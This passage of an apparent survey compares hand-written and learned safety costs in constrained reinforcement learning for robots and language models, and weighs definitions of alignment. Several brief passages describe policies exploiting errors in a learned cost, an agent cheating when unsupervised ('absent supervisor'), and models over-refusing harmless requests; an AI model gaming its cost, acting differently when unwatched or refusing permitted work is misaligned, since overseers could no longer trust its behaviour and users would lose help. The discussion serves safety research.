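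Transfer between robots can work better than transfer between tasks. Chirra and colleagues used the cost they learned with the Point robot to train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. In the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 and incurred a cost of 37.31, compared with 1.45 and 40.86 when it was trained on the true cost. They trained the cost network without measurements of the robot's own speed and acceleration, so it could learn only about the surroundings. Baert and colleagues included such measurements, and their rules also transferred better between robots doing the same task than between tasks. However, the Car robot lost two thirds of its reward when it used the Point robot's Goal rules.

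The most realistic test used recordings of real traffic on German motorways. The learned rules required a minimum distance of 18.83 from the car in front and a forward speed between 20.67 and 47.47, or about 74 to 171 km/h if the units are metres per second. Policies trained with these rules left the road and hit other cars less often than policies whose reward included hand-written penalties for both events. This is a rare case where a cost based on human behaviour beat a hand-written one. But the learned rules were applied as a constraint, while the hand-written penalties were part of the reward, and that difference may explain some of the improvement.

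The motorway rules also have the same problem as the Push task. A car that slows down in a traffic jam breaks the minimum-speed rule, presumably because the recordings contained little or no slower traffic. Another rule makes the car move one lane to the left in some situations, and Baert and colleagues say it is debatable whether anyone would want this. They could notice it because this learned cost is a list of rules.

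### Is Safe RLHF suited to robots?

Safe RLHF was designed for language models, which produce one response and receive one score. In the conference abstract *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) call it "less suitable" for robots that act over many steps, because errors in the learned models accumulate and constrained reinforcement learning is unstable.

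Errors in a learned cost model can accumulate over an episode. If the model wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, it adds about 10 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode, which is 40% of Safety Gym's usual limit of 25. In a chat model, the same error rate affects one safe response in a hundred. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel over an episode, but a policy can learn to exploit errors that lower its estimated cost.

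Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) test the claim on recorded runs in the full paper, which has the same title. They adapt Safe RLHF by learning a reward and a cost from feedback, then training with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which predicts good actions from recorded sequences. They also report results for CDT with the true reward and cost, so both cases use the same optimiser. The table shows average reward on a scale based on the recorded runs, and cost as a multiple of the limit.

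| Simulator | CDT, true reward and cost | CDT, learned (Safe RLHF) | PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 10 tasks | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.22 / 0.89 |
| BulletGym, 4 tasks | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive (driving), 3 tasks | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

(For PreSa in Safety Gym, the paper prints an average cost of 0.78, but its ten results average 0.89.)

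Learning the reward and cost raised the average cost in all three simulators. With the learned values, CDT met the limit in five of the 17 tasks, counting one with a cost of exactly 1.0. With the true values, it met the limit in seven and missed it in ten, so most of the failures can't be blamed on the learned cost. In three Safety Gym tasks, the learned version met the limit and the version with the true values did not. The experiment replaced the reward and the cost together, so it is hard to say how much the cost model contributed to the worse results.

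PreSa, which Gong and colleagues propose instead, trains a policy without a separate cost model. It compares how likely the new policy and a reference policy are to take the actions in a recorded segment. Safe segments should become more likely under the new policy, and unsafe ones less likely. The difference between the two likelihoods gives a probability that the policy "classifies" the segment correctly. The policy learns which segments people prefer while training requires this probability to average at least $\delta$, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the preference learning against the safety constraint.

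PreSa met the limit in 14 of the 17 tasks, though usually with a low reward. Its constraint is harder to interpret than a limit on cost. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, the true cost was 2.21 times the limit with $\delta = 0.55$, 1.13 times with $\delta = 0.85$ and 0.72 times with $\delta = 0.95$. A designer without access to the true cost would not know that 0.85 was too low. With real people as judges, the designer could find out only by showing them the finished policy's behaviour.

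Gong and colleagues did this in two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People supplied the training feedback and later judged the results without knowing which method had produced them.

| Training method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate safety labels | 87% | 83% |
| One combined preference, no cost model | 80% | 73% |
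| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% |

The test was small, with ten runs per method for each of three training seeds, but it suggests that the benefit of separate safety labels depends on how the training procedure uses them. PreSa benefited from them. Safe RLHF also used them but did worse than a method trained on a single combined preference.

Together with the results for RLSF and TraCeS, these results suggest that long episodes alone don't rule out learned costs. RLSF and TraCeS train in the simulator and collect fresh labels as the policy changes, whereas this version of Safe RLHF learns from a fixed set of recordings and gets no correction when the policy reaches unfamiliar situations. Dai and colleagues also used fresh labels in each round for language models. The finding against Safe RLHF on robots is best read as applying to one offline version of it.

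### Preferences that come from a threshold

Some robotics researchers describe their methods in terms of human preferences but don't collect any. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that already earns high rewards and make it safer with a small set of safe and unsafe runs. They call the result "safety alignment" and argue that people find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to give one drive a score such as 7.3 out of 10. In their experiments, however, a run counts as preferred if it has a high reward and its simulator cost is below a threshold.

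PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, without a reward model. Two recorded robot runs rarely pass through exactly the same state, so PREFINE pairs an action from one run with an alternative that the current policy generates in the same state. It then trains as if the alternative were worse when the recorded run was safe, and better when the run was unsafe.

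These assumptions are often wrong for individual actions. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons with contradictory cost labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% in HalfCheetah and from about 54% to 38% for the Walker robot. A second term in the objective, which imitates the safe runs, limits the effect of these errors. They report that PREFINE reduced violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while largely keeping the original reward.

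PREFINE shows that a designer can build safety into an existing policy using few resources. Its preferences contain only information from the hand-written cost and reward, so they provide no evidence about human judgement. The same is true of RLSF, TraCeS and the simulator tests of PreSa. Labels derived from a simulator's cost leave out anything the cost leaves out, such as damage to a vase.

### Written rules for a language model

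OpenAI researchers tried the reverse for chat models. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found that human feedback often failed to convey the behaviour they wanted. When annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Unclear instructions to annotators could also make a model refuse too often or lecture its users. Fixing these problems normally means paying annotators to label data again.

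Their alternative starts with a written policy on which requests the model should refuse and how. The policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and defines three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more careful, for example by acknowledging the feelings of someone who asks about methods of self-harm. The third type is to comply, which the model should do for all other requests, including some that merely discuss harmful material.

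Four components turn the policy into a number.

1. *Propositions.* Researchers break the policy into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgmental language".
2. *Rules.* For each type of desired response, they write down which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
3. *Grader.* A language model reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The system uses the probability of "yes" as a number between 0 and 1.
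4. *Weights.* Another model writes good and bad responses to order, and a simple linear model learns weights that rank them as the rules require.

During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for one proposition, and $w_i$ is its weight. Further values of $\phi_i$ are the probabilities that the response is ideal, less good or unacceptable as a whole.

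Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −4 for complying. These numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Response | Helpfulness | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Score from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
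| Instructions for the crime | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −3.90 | −0.90 |

If responses were ranked only on helpfulness, the one that gives the instructions would come first. The written rules rank the polite refusal first, above the refusal that lectures the user, although both refusals are safe. A cost that measured only harm would score the two refusals the same.

The method needed little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to check and improve the grader's instructions, whereas Sparrow, an earlier system that combined rules with human feedback, needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. The smallest grader model judged propositions correctly only 43.78% of the time, worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions, while the largest was correct 93.63% of the time. Even the largest was far less exact than a simulator's contact sensor. If a verdict depended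 on three propositions and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 82% of the time.

Mu and colleagues summarise their results with an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is high only when both are high. A model that was always safe but useful only 85% of the time would score about 92.

| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Written rules | 97.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 95.8 |
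| Human feedback on safety | 91.7 |

The model trained with written rules was about as safe as the one trained with human feedback, and it scored higher because it refused fewer harmless requests. The model trained with human feedback scored below even the one trained only for helpfulness, which suggests that, on this measure, its over-refusals reduced usefulness more than they added to safety.

This tests the source of the signal more directly than any of the robot experiments, because it compares written rules with real annotators for the same kind of system. But the comparison favours the rules, because they are a detailed version of the researchers' policy, which also defines what a correct response is. Annotators who disagreed with the policy or misunderstood it would lower the score, even if their judgement was reasonable. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already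 agreed on the policy, much as the cost and limit are taken as given in the theory of constrained reinforcement learning.

The rules also don't form a constraint, because their weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning and there is no cost limit. A very high helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a violation. The method therefore differs from Safe RLHF in the optimiser as well as in the source of the signal. A designer could, however, use the grader's probabilities as a cost with a Lagrange multiplier. A limit of 0.02 on the average probability of "complies" for requests that the model should refuse would then let the model comply with roughly one in fifty of them, as long as the grader's probabilities are accurate.

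OpenAI's researchers describe this as a method for a production system that they retrain whenever the desired behaviour changes. Rules suit that purpose because a researcher can add a proposition and refit the weights. Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also uses feedback from a language model, relies on broader principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, and leaves the meaning of "harmful" to the model's judgement. The OpenAI paper dates from 2024, so it isn't evidence of how much laboratories rely on either approach today, but it shows that learned judgements aren't the only practical option for text.

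### When a language model writes the robot's cost

A language model can also write a cost formula. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) give the model a description of a robot's task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost functions, and it writes code for several new cost functions. People may add imperfect ones of their own. The researchers then filter out code that doesn't run, and a person rejects any function that plainly contradicts the safety requirement. The system briefly trains a policy on each remaining function, scores the results, combines the functions in proportion to their scores and prompts the language model to improve on the combination.

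The language model also writes the scoring function. This choice had visible effects in a task where a Point robot had to reach a goal among hazards.

| Training | Completed the task | Entered a hazard | Training time, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no generated cost | 100% | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| E²CFD, first scoring function | 100% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
| E²CFD, first scoring function, early scoring | 100% | 2.3% | 1.08 |
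| E²CFD, second scoring function | 86.7% | 1.3% | 1.79 |
| E²CFD, second scoring function, early scoring | 100% | 3.9% | 1.11 |

Wang and colleagues report that the generated costs were competitive with their best hand-written ones and led to safer policies than PPO-Lagrangian and several other constrained methods with a cost limit of 10. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one task with three training seeds and hazards that never moved. A cost function could do well there by penalizing fixed locations, which would fail in standard Safety Gym, where the layout changes every episode.

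The generated cost also enters the reward as a penalty, so the policy isn't trained against a limit. This may explain some of the generated cost's advantage, because the policy still earns more reward by lowering the cost after a limit would have been met. A fairer test would give the generated cost and the original one to the same constrained optimiser.

E²CFD produces readable code, as a human designer would, but the choices in the code come from a language model's general training. An engineer can inspect the formula before it is used, and the framework depends on such a check because the model often overlooks some requirements. The engineer can spot a penalty with the wrong sign more easily than a missing one, so the generated cost has the same main weakness as hand-written costs.

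### Source or domain?

These cases show that some of the usual contrasts between hand-written and learned costs come from the domain. Simulated robots have an exact measure of harm because the simulator tracks every object, so researchers can check a learned cost against the true one. When Gong and colleagues used real human feedback on driving, they had no true cost and needed people to judge the finished policy, as evaluators do with a chat model. A written rule for text needs a neural network to decide whether a response breaks it, and a rule about vases may need one too on a physical robot. Errors that build up over a long episode also come from the domain, since they affect any imperfect cost, including a hand-written rule applied by an unreliable detector.

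Other differences do depend on whether the cost is learned or written. Costs learned from behaviour or labels pick up whatever accompanies danger in the data, such as the slow movements of a robot pushing a box or the places that robots pass before an accident. A written rule doesn't acquire such associations, although the network that applies it may. Written rules are also easier to amend, for both robots and language models, but only once someone has noticed a fault.

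How readable a cost is depends on its form, not on its domain or source. The motorway rules came from data, and a person can read them line by line. The form also determines how easily a person can interpret a limit. RLSF learns a 0/1 cost, so a limit of 40 still means 40 steps that the network classifies as unsafe, whereas the signed scores of Safe RLHF have no such unit. A designer who wants a cost that reflects human judgement can therefore keep much of the clarity of a hand-written one, but loses some detail about how severe each harm is.

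## Which of the two deserves the name alignment?

Under the main definitions of "alignment", neither a hand-written cost nor a learned one makes a policy aligned by itself, although either can help. Alignment is a property of the system that training produces, and whether a system has it depends on the definition. Anyone can check whether the term "RLHF" applies by looking at the data, because it describes where the training signal comes from.

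### What "RLHF" covers

Human feedback is a person's judgement of something the system did. A designer who writes "one point for every step in a hazard" also uses judgement, but before the system has acted, and the simulator then calculates the cost without further human input. Training a robot with PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym's cost is therefore not RLHF, even though people chose every part of the objective.

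The label "RLHF" sometimes describes only part of a training run. Suppose a team trains a chat model with a reward model built from human comparisons and subtracts a fixed penalty for every phrase on a banned list. The helpfulness signal comes from human feedback, but the only safety signal is a written rule. RLSF and PREFINE learn from labels or preferences, but their simulator experiments also used no human feedback on safety, because a script supplied the judgements.

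The label also applies whether or not the result is good. Dai and colleagues warn that a bad actor could use their published data to fine-tune a model "with reversed objectives". Multiplying every cost by −1 would be enough to reward harmful responses. The procedure would still be RLHF, with the same annotators, data and optimiser as Safe RLHF.

### Three definitions of alignment

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and they count any policy that behaves this way as a solution. They leave open how the user communicates those intentions, listing demonstrations, scores, comparisons and an explicit objective function among the possible ways. By this definition, a hand-written cost is a legitimate way to tell a system what its user wants.

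They also point out that if any aligned behaviour exists, some reward function makes it optimal. The same argument works for costs. Let $H$ be the set of histories (complete records of what the system observed and did) that match the user's intentions, and define

$$c(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \text{ is in } H,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a limit of zero, this cost permits only aligned behaviour. The argument proves that a perfect cost exists but doesn't help anyone find it. A designer might write a good approximation as a formula, or a network might learn one from examples, and the definition applies equally to both.

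Christiano (2018) defines alignment more narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calling an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. An assistant that fails to foresee a harmful side effect can still be aligned too. Christiano later called this property "intent alignment" in an AXRP podcast interview (2021).

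Christiano's definition is hard to apply to the robots in Safety Gym. He notes that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned. The Point robot senses hazards and goals but can't recognise an operator or ask whether a vase matters, so it may be too simple to be either aligned or misaligned in this sense.

Christiano also separates alignment from the wider problem of control, which is how to cope with a system whose preferences may differ from its operator's. Alignment avoids that difference, while a secure box only limits the damage from it. Training against a cost changes the policy, so it can be an attempt at alignment. The automaton that Quint and colleagues used to block forbidden actions is closer to the box, because it stops the action without changing what the policy would choose.

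The third account distinguishes several things a system could be aligned with, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six. The table applies them to an invented case in which a person trying to give up smoking tells a home robot, "Bring me my cigarettes as fast as you can."

| Aligned with | The robot does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Drives at full speed and knocks over a vase |
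| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Brings the cigarettes quickly without breaking anything |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Brings cigarettes every evening, because the person usually smokes then |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | May leave the cigarettes where they are |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Helps the person to stop smoking |
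| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Also considers a child who would breathe the smoke |

A robot can meet one of these standards and fail another, so "aligned" means little unless the target is specified. Gabriel favours values as the target, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. A constrained Markov decision process has a similar structure, since the policy can maximize reward as long as the cost stays within its limit.

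He also distinguishes a minimalist aim, to follow some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, to follow the best scheme. A safety cost, whether hand-written or learned, serves only the minimalist aim. For example, a robot that stands still can satisfy a cost limit without doing anything its owner wants.

### Whose intentions does a cost express?

When a user asks Safe RLHF's policy how to become a serial killer, the policy should refuse. By a strict reading of Leike and colleagues' definition, that refusal is misaligned with the user, who intended to get advice. They set this problem aside by considering only one agent and one user, leaving open whose preferences should count, how to combine them and when an agent should disobey. A chat model's safety cost is partly meant to stop the model from doing what some users intend, so it must reflect someone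 else's intentions.

A hand-written cost usually reflects its designer's judgment. If the designer of the delivery car allows 0.1 collisions per trip, that limit reflects what the designer, or the employer, considers acceptable. Pedestrians would probably choose a different number. Writing the limit down lets them see it and object, but it doesn't give them a say in setting it.

The source of a learned cost is harder to trace. Safe RLHF's labels come from annotators, but the researchers wrote the categories of harm, the annotation guides and the answer key for the entrance test. The guides were meant to improve what Dai and colleagues call the "alignment between the crowdworkers and the research team". A candidate who consistently disagreed with the team about what counts as harmful was unlikely to pass the test and contribute labels.

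Hand-written and learned costs are therefore less distinct than their names suggest. In Safe RLHF, the researchers wrote the standard, annotators applied it to examples, and a network learned to imitate their verdicts. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also combine a written policy with a network that detects whether a response follows it. The Safe RLHF annotators still used their own judgement, because a category such as "controversial topics, politics" leaves much open to interpretation, and their harmlessness rankings record assessments of severity that the categories don't specify.

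Dai and colleagues call Safe RLHF an algorithm for "human value alignment". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the policy came much closer to one team's standard of harmlessness, as 70 trained annotators applied it.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

In 2019, Ray and colleagues answered an unattributed criticism that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". A designer can make a mistake in a reward function that leads to unsafe behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward function, and typically cost functions as well, and the designer can make mistakes in those too.

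The criticism is right in the vase example. If the designer forgets to protect the vase, the robot may hit it whether it was trained with a penalty in its reward or with a constraint, because in both cases the designer has to list the harmful events.

But a designer who uses a penalty must also guess how large it should be. A constraint removes this source of error, because the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead, but it leaves the other source in place.

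Ray and colleagues accepted that much of AI safety research tries to avoid hand-written specifications because these can omit a harm or accidentally encourage one. But they argued that constraints are compatible with this research, because a cost can also come from human data, as it later did in Safe RLHF.

This reply shows that constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need a hand-written cost, but it doesn't defend hand-written costs against the criticism. A version of the criticism also applies to learned costs. In Safe RLHF, mistakes can come from the categories, the annotators' verdicts or the network's generalisation. Gabriel makes the same point about methods that learn values from people. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to exclude some people, so the question of what AI should be aligned with "simply returns in different guises".

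### Does a learned "don't" transfer better than a learned "do"?

Ray and colleagues also conjectured that constraints would make safety requirements easier to learn, easier to transfer between tasks and more reliable to enforce. They reasoned that learning algorithms usually need less data when they use knowledge of a problem's structure, and that dividing a specification into "do"s and "don't"s provides such knowledge. They argued that a reward learned for assembling one product may be of little use for another, but a cost for striking a human would still apply.

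Later experiments give mixed support for the conjecture about transfer between tasks. The safety rules that Baert and colleagues learned from demonstrations transferred poorly between Safety Gym tasks. Chirra and colleagues had better results when they moved a learned cost to another robot, but they kept the task the same.

The conjecture compares costs with rewards, and both experiments transferred only costs, so neither contradicts it. A reward learned from reaching circles might have been even less useful for pushing boxes. The conjecture could therefore be true even if learned costs transfer too poorly to be useful.

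The results weaken the argument behind the conjecture. Someone has already separated the rule "Do not physically strike a human" from the task, while a network or decision tree has to learn it from data that also contains behavior specific to one robot's job. Even this rule has limits. A physiotherapy robot has to press on a patient's back, so a cost learned from factory robots might prohibit its work.

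A limited kind of transfer has worked for language models. Peng and colleagues made a Llama policy safer with Safe RLHF's cost model, which was trained on other models' responses. The policy was new, but the task was still to answer a single prompt, and the standard of harm was the same.

Safe RLHF better supports the claim that a prohibition is easier to learn separately. Separate safety judgements led to a safer model than a single combined preference did, although they did not make annotators more consistent in every dataset. Safe RLHF-V's comparison of adjustable and fixed weights also suggests that constraints enforce safety more reliably.

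Even if a cost function transfers perfectly to a new task, the policy may become unsafe. Ray and colleagues proposed an experiment in which the task changes but the safety requirements stay the same. They were concerned that the agent might forget how to behave safely while learning the new task. Reusing the cost would help retrain the agent, but it would not prevent accidents before the agent had relearned safe behavior.

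### The case for reserving the word for learned costs

The best reason to reserve the word "alignment" for costs learned from people is that some intentions are hard to write down. Leike and colleagues observe that a user may understand the goal only implicitly, so a system may have to learn the specification. They compare this with telling cats from dogs in pictures, which networks can learn from labelled examples although nobody has written a good formula for it. Many harms in text are similar. For example, an annotator can recognise that a Python program ranks officials by race without having a definition that covers every such program.

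Hand-written measures can also fail badly when a system optimises them. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a formula that scores machine translations. They call it a poor proxy for real performance and say that optimising it directly leads to degenerate results. A person reading the translations would notice that they were bad.

Their case for learning assumes that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fits a refusal or an insult better than a chemical recipe, which an annotator may be unable to judge without training in chemistry. They also envision users giving feedback to the agents that will serve them. Safe RLHF's annotators are not its users, so their feedback doesn't directly express the users' intentions.

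The argument shows that learning is sometimes necessary, but not that it is always necessary or that a learned cost is correct. A cost model that learned from annotators can still misrepresent their intentions, for example by giving a harmless refusal a high score.

### The case for including written costs

People outside AI already put safety intentions in writing. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers do it. They identify possible losses and the hazards that lead to them, estimate how severe and frequent each incident would be, and state the conditions that must hold before they consider the risk under control. They schedule reviews throughout a system's life and treat safety as a property of the whole system, because its parts can be dangerous in combination.

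Achiam thinks most AI safety researchers don't know these practices. Some conclude that because AI behaviour is hard to specify, older methods of specification are unlikely to apply and researchers should ignore them. He admits few people hold this view in full but says weaker forms are common, and he rejects it as "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". He advocates explicit constraints to try to connect AI safety with engineering practice. As an author of CPO and Safety Gym, he helped build the approach he is defending.

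The argument is strong where engineers can name the hazard and measure it, because they can then write a requirement that expresses exactly what they intend and check whether the system meets it. The argument is weaker for open-ended language. Achiam acknowledges that even the best constrained algorithm won't make an AI system give reliable medical advice if nobody has assembled correct medical data and a way to evaluate the answers. He also says that Safety Gym can test a learning procedure but can't show that a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude stand-ins for real ones.

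Constraints also have philosophical support. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that resist aggregation, so a benefit to many people doesn't justify violating the rights of one. He thinks constrained optimisation may be the most promising way to make reinforcement learning respect such claims. But he notes that people must specify the constraints fully in advance, and that the trained systems tend to respect them only approximately.

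Safe RLHF has since relaxed the first requirement, because it learns a cost model and so nobody has to specify the constraint in full. The second problem remains for both kinds of cost. A limit on an average is also a poor way to represent a right. If the delivery car may cause 0.1 collisions per trip, the limit permits a collision on one trip in ten, even if the same pedestrian is hit every time. A limit of zero at every step would come closer to a right not to be hit.

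### Are labels and preferences only proxies?

A third position is that neither kind of cost deserves the name alignment, because rules, labels and preferences are all proxies for something else. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe some of the method's limitations as fundamental. Dai and colleagues cite this work for the point that optimising a single preference can lead a model to a merely local optimum.

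Philosophers have several objections to preferences as a target. Gabriel gives three for revealed preferences, which a system infers from behaviour.

1. *Harm to oneself.* People choose things that harm them, for example because of addiction or ignorance.
2. *Control over others.* People have preferences about how others should live, and some want others to suffer.
3. *Adaptation.* People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve, so a system that follows their preferences can entrench an injustice.

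*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for reliable alignment, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a similar criticism of instructions and intentions, which can also be misinformed, irrational or unethical. A designer's written rule can therefore be as faulty as an annotator's preference.

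Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that AI systems should be aligned with preferences, whether those of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. They propose aligning each system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

This criticism applies more strongly to Safe RLHF's reward model than to its cost model, because annotators can assign safety labels by applying a written standard, regardless of their own preferences. The safety labels therefore resemble what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, except that a research team wrote the standard without negotiating it with the people affected.

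Traffic law comes closer to their proposal. It sets standards for the role of driver, and legislatures adopt it through a public process. OpenAI used traffic safety standards as an example of what a constraint on a self-driving car should enforce. In this case, a hand-written cost would have the best claim to express an agreed standard.

Every cost is a proxy, so a definition of alignment that excluded systems trained on imperfect measures would exclude every system. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by treating alignment as a matter of degree. They consider complete trust impossible and unnecessary, and aim for enough evidence to say confidently that a new system is more aligned than current ones. On that view, training with a proxy cost can improve alignment, even though staying within the cost limit doesn't prove that a system is aligned.

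### A speed limit

Reserving the name "alignment" for learned costs could exclude the robot that follows its owner's intent more accurately. Suppose the owner of a workshop wants a robot to stay at or below one metre per second near people. A designer writes a cost of 1 for every faster step and sets the limit at zero, and the trained robot never breaks the rule. It does what the owner intended, and no annotators were needed. A network trained on clips labelled "too fast" or "fine" might put the threshold at 0.9 or 1.2 metres per second instead.

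The written rule is less accurate in an emergency. If a shelf starts to fall, the owner would probably want the robot to move out of a worker's way as fast as it could. The rule forbids this unless the designer included an exception. Without one, the robot is, in Gabriel's terms, aligned with the owner's instruction but not the owner's intention.

### A harm that nobody listed

A robot that breaks a vase its cost function leaves out is misaligned in the sense used by Leike and colleagues if its owner wanted the vase kept whole, because its behaviour conflicts with what the owner wanted. For Christiano, a robot that fails to foresee the damage may still be aligned, but one that sees the danger and doesn't care is not, even though the total cost is zero in both cases.

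A learned cost has an advantage because an annotator who watches the robot can object to the broken vase even if nobody had thought of vases beforehand. Safe RLHF gives up part of this advantage by fixing 14 categories of harm in advance. Suppose a response encourages a lonely user to confide in the chatbot instead of friends. If an annotator finds this harmful but can't place it in any of the categories, the correct label under the guidelines is "safe".

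The annotator can still rank the response as more harmful than another safe one. This would raise its cost relative to the other response, but the safe label would push that cost below zero, so the policy could produce the response without exceeding a limit of zero. Adding a 15th category would fix the problem, just as adding the vase to the list does for the robot, but someone has to notice each omission first.

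### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke about a religious minority. Thirty belong to the minority, and 27 of them call the joke harmful. Only three of the other 70 do. The total is 30 out of 100, so under the Bradley-Terry reading the joke has a cost of −0.85 and counts as safe. A cost model trained only on the minority's labels would give it a cost of $\ln(27/3) = 2.20$ and count it as unsafe.

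Constrained reinforcement learning allows several costs with separate limits, so researchers could train one cost model for each group and require the policy to stay within both limits. They could also let the majority prevail. The labels don't determine which option they should choose. With a written rule, a committee faces the same disagreement earlier, when it decides whether to prohibit such jokes, and its members at least know that they are making a choice.

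Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Neither hand-written nor learned costs include a process for finding such principles. Safe RLHF's entrance test could hide disagreement by screening out candidate annotators whose views differed from the answer key.

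### Good behaviour only under the training cost

A policy can satisfy its training cost and still behave badly, either because the cost is wrong or because the policy behaves differently when nobody is measuring it. Leike and colleagues call the second problem the "absent supervisor", in which an agent has an incentive to cheat when unsupervised. They also distinguish alignment of the reward model from alignment of the policy, and the same distinction applies to costs.

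| | The policy obeys the cost | The policy does not obey the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cost matches the intention | Behaviour is as intended | A robot exceeds a sensible collision limit |
| The cost does not match the intention | A robot avoids every hazard but breaks the vase | Behaviour may be harmful in both ways |

Only the top-left case meets Leike and colleagues' definition of alignment, and it does so whether the cost was written or learned. To recognise this case, a tester needs a measure that was not used in training. In the RePO experiments, for example, GPT-4 rated far fewer of the Safe RLHF policies' responses as safe than the training cost model did, a gap that the training cost alone would not have revealed.

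For Christiano, even a good result on an independent test doesn't settle whether a policy is aligned. He warns against assuming that a system's motives match its training objective, and compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them try to maximise it. A policy trained to keep its cost low may have learned to avoid harm, or only to avoid what the cost function penalises. If both kinds of policy give the same answers on every test prompt, the tests can't distinguish them, and knowing whether the cost was written by hand or learned from people doesn't help.
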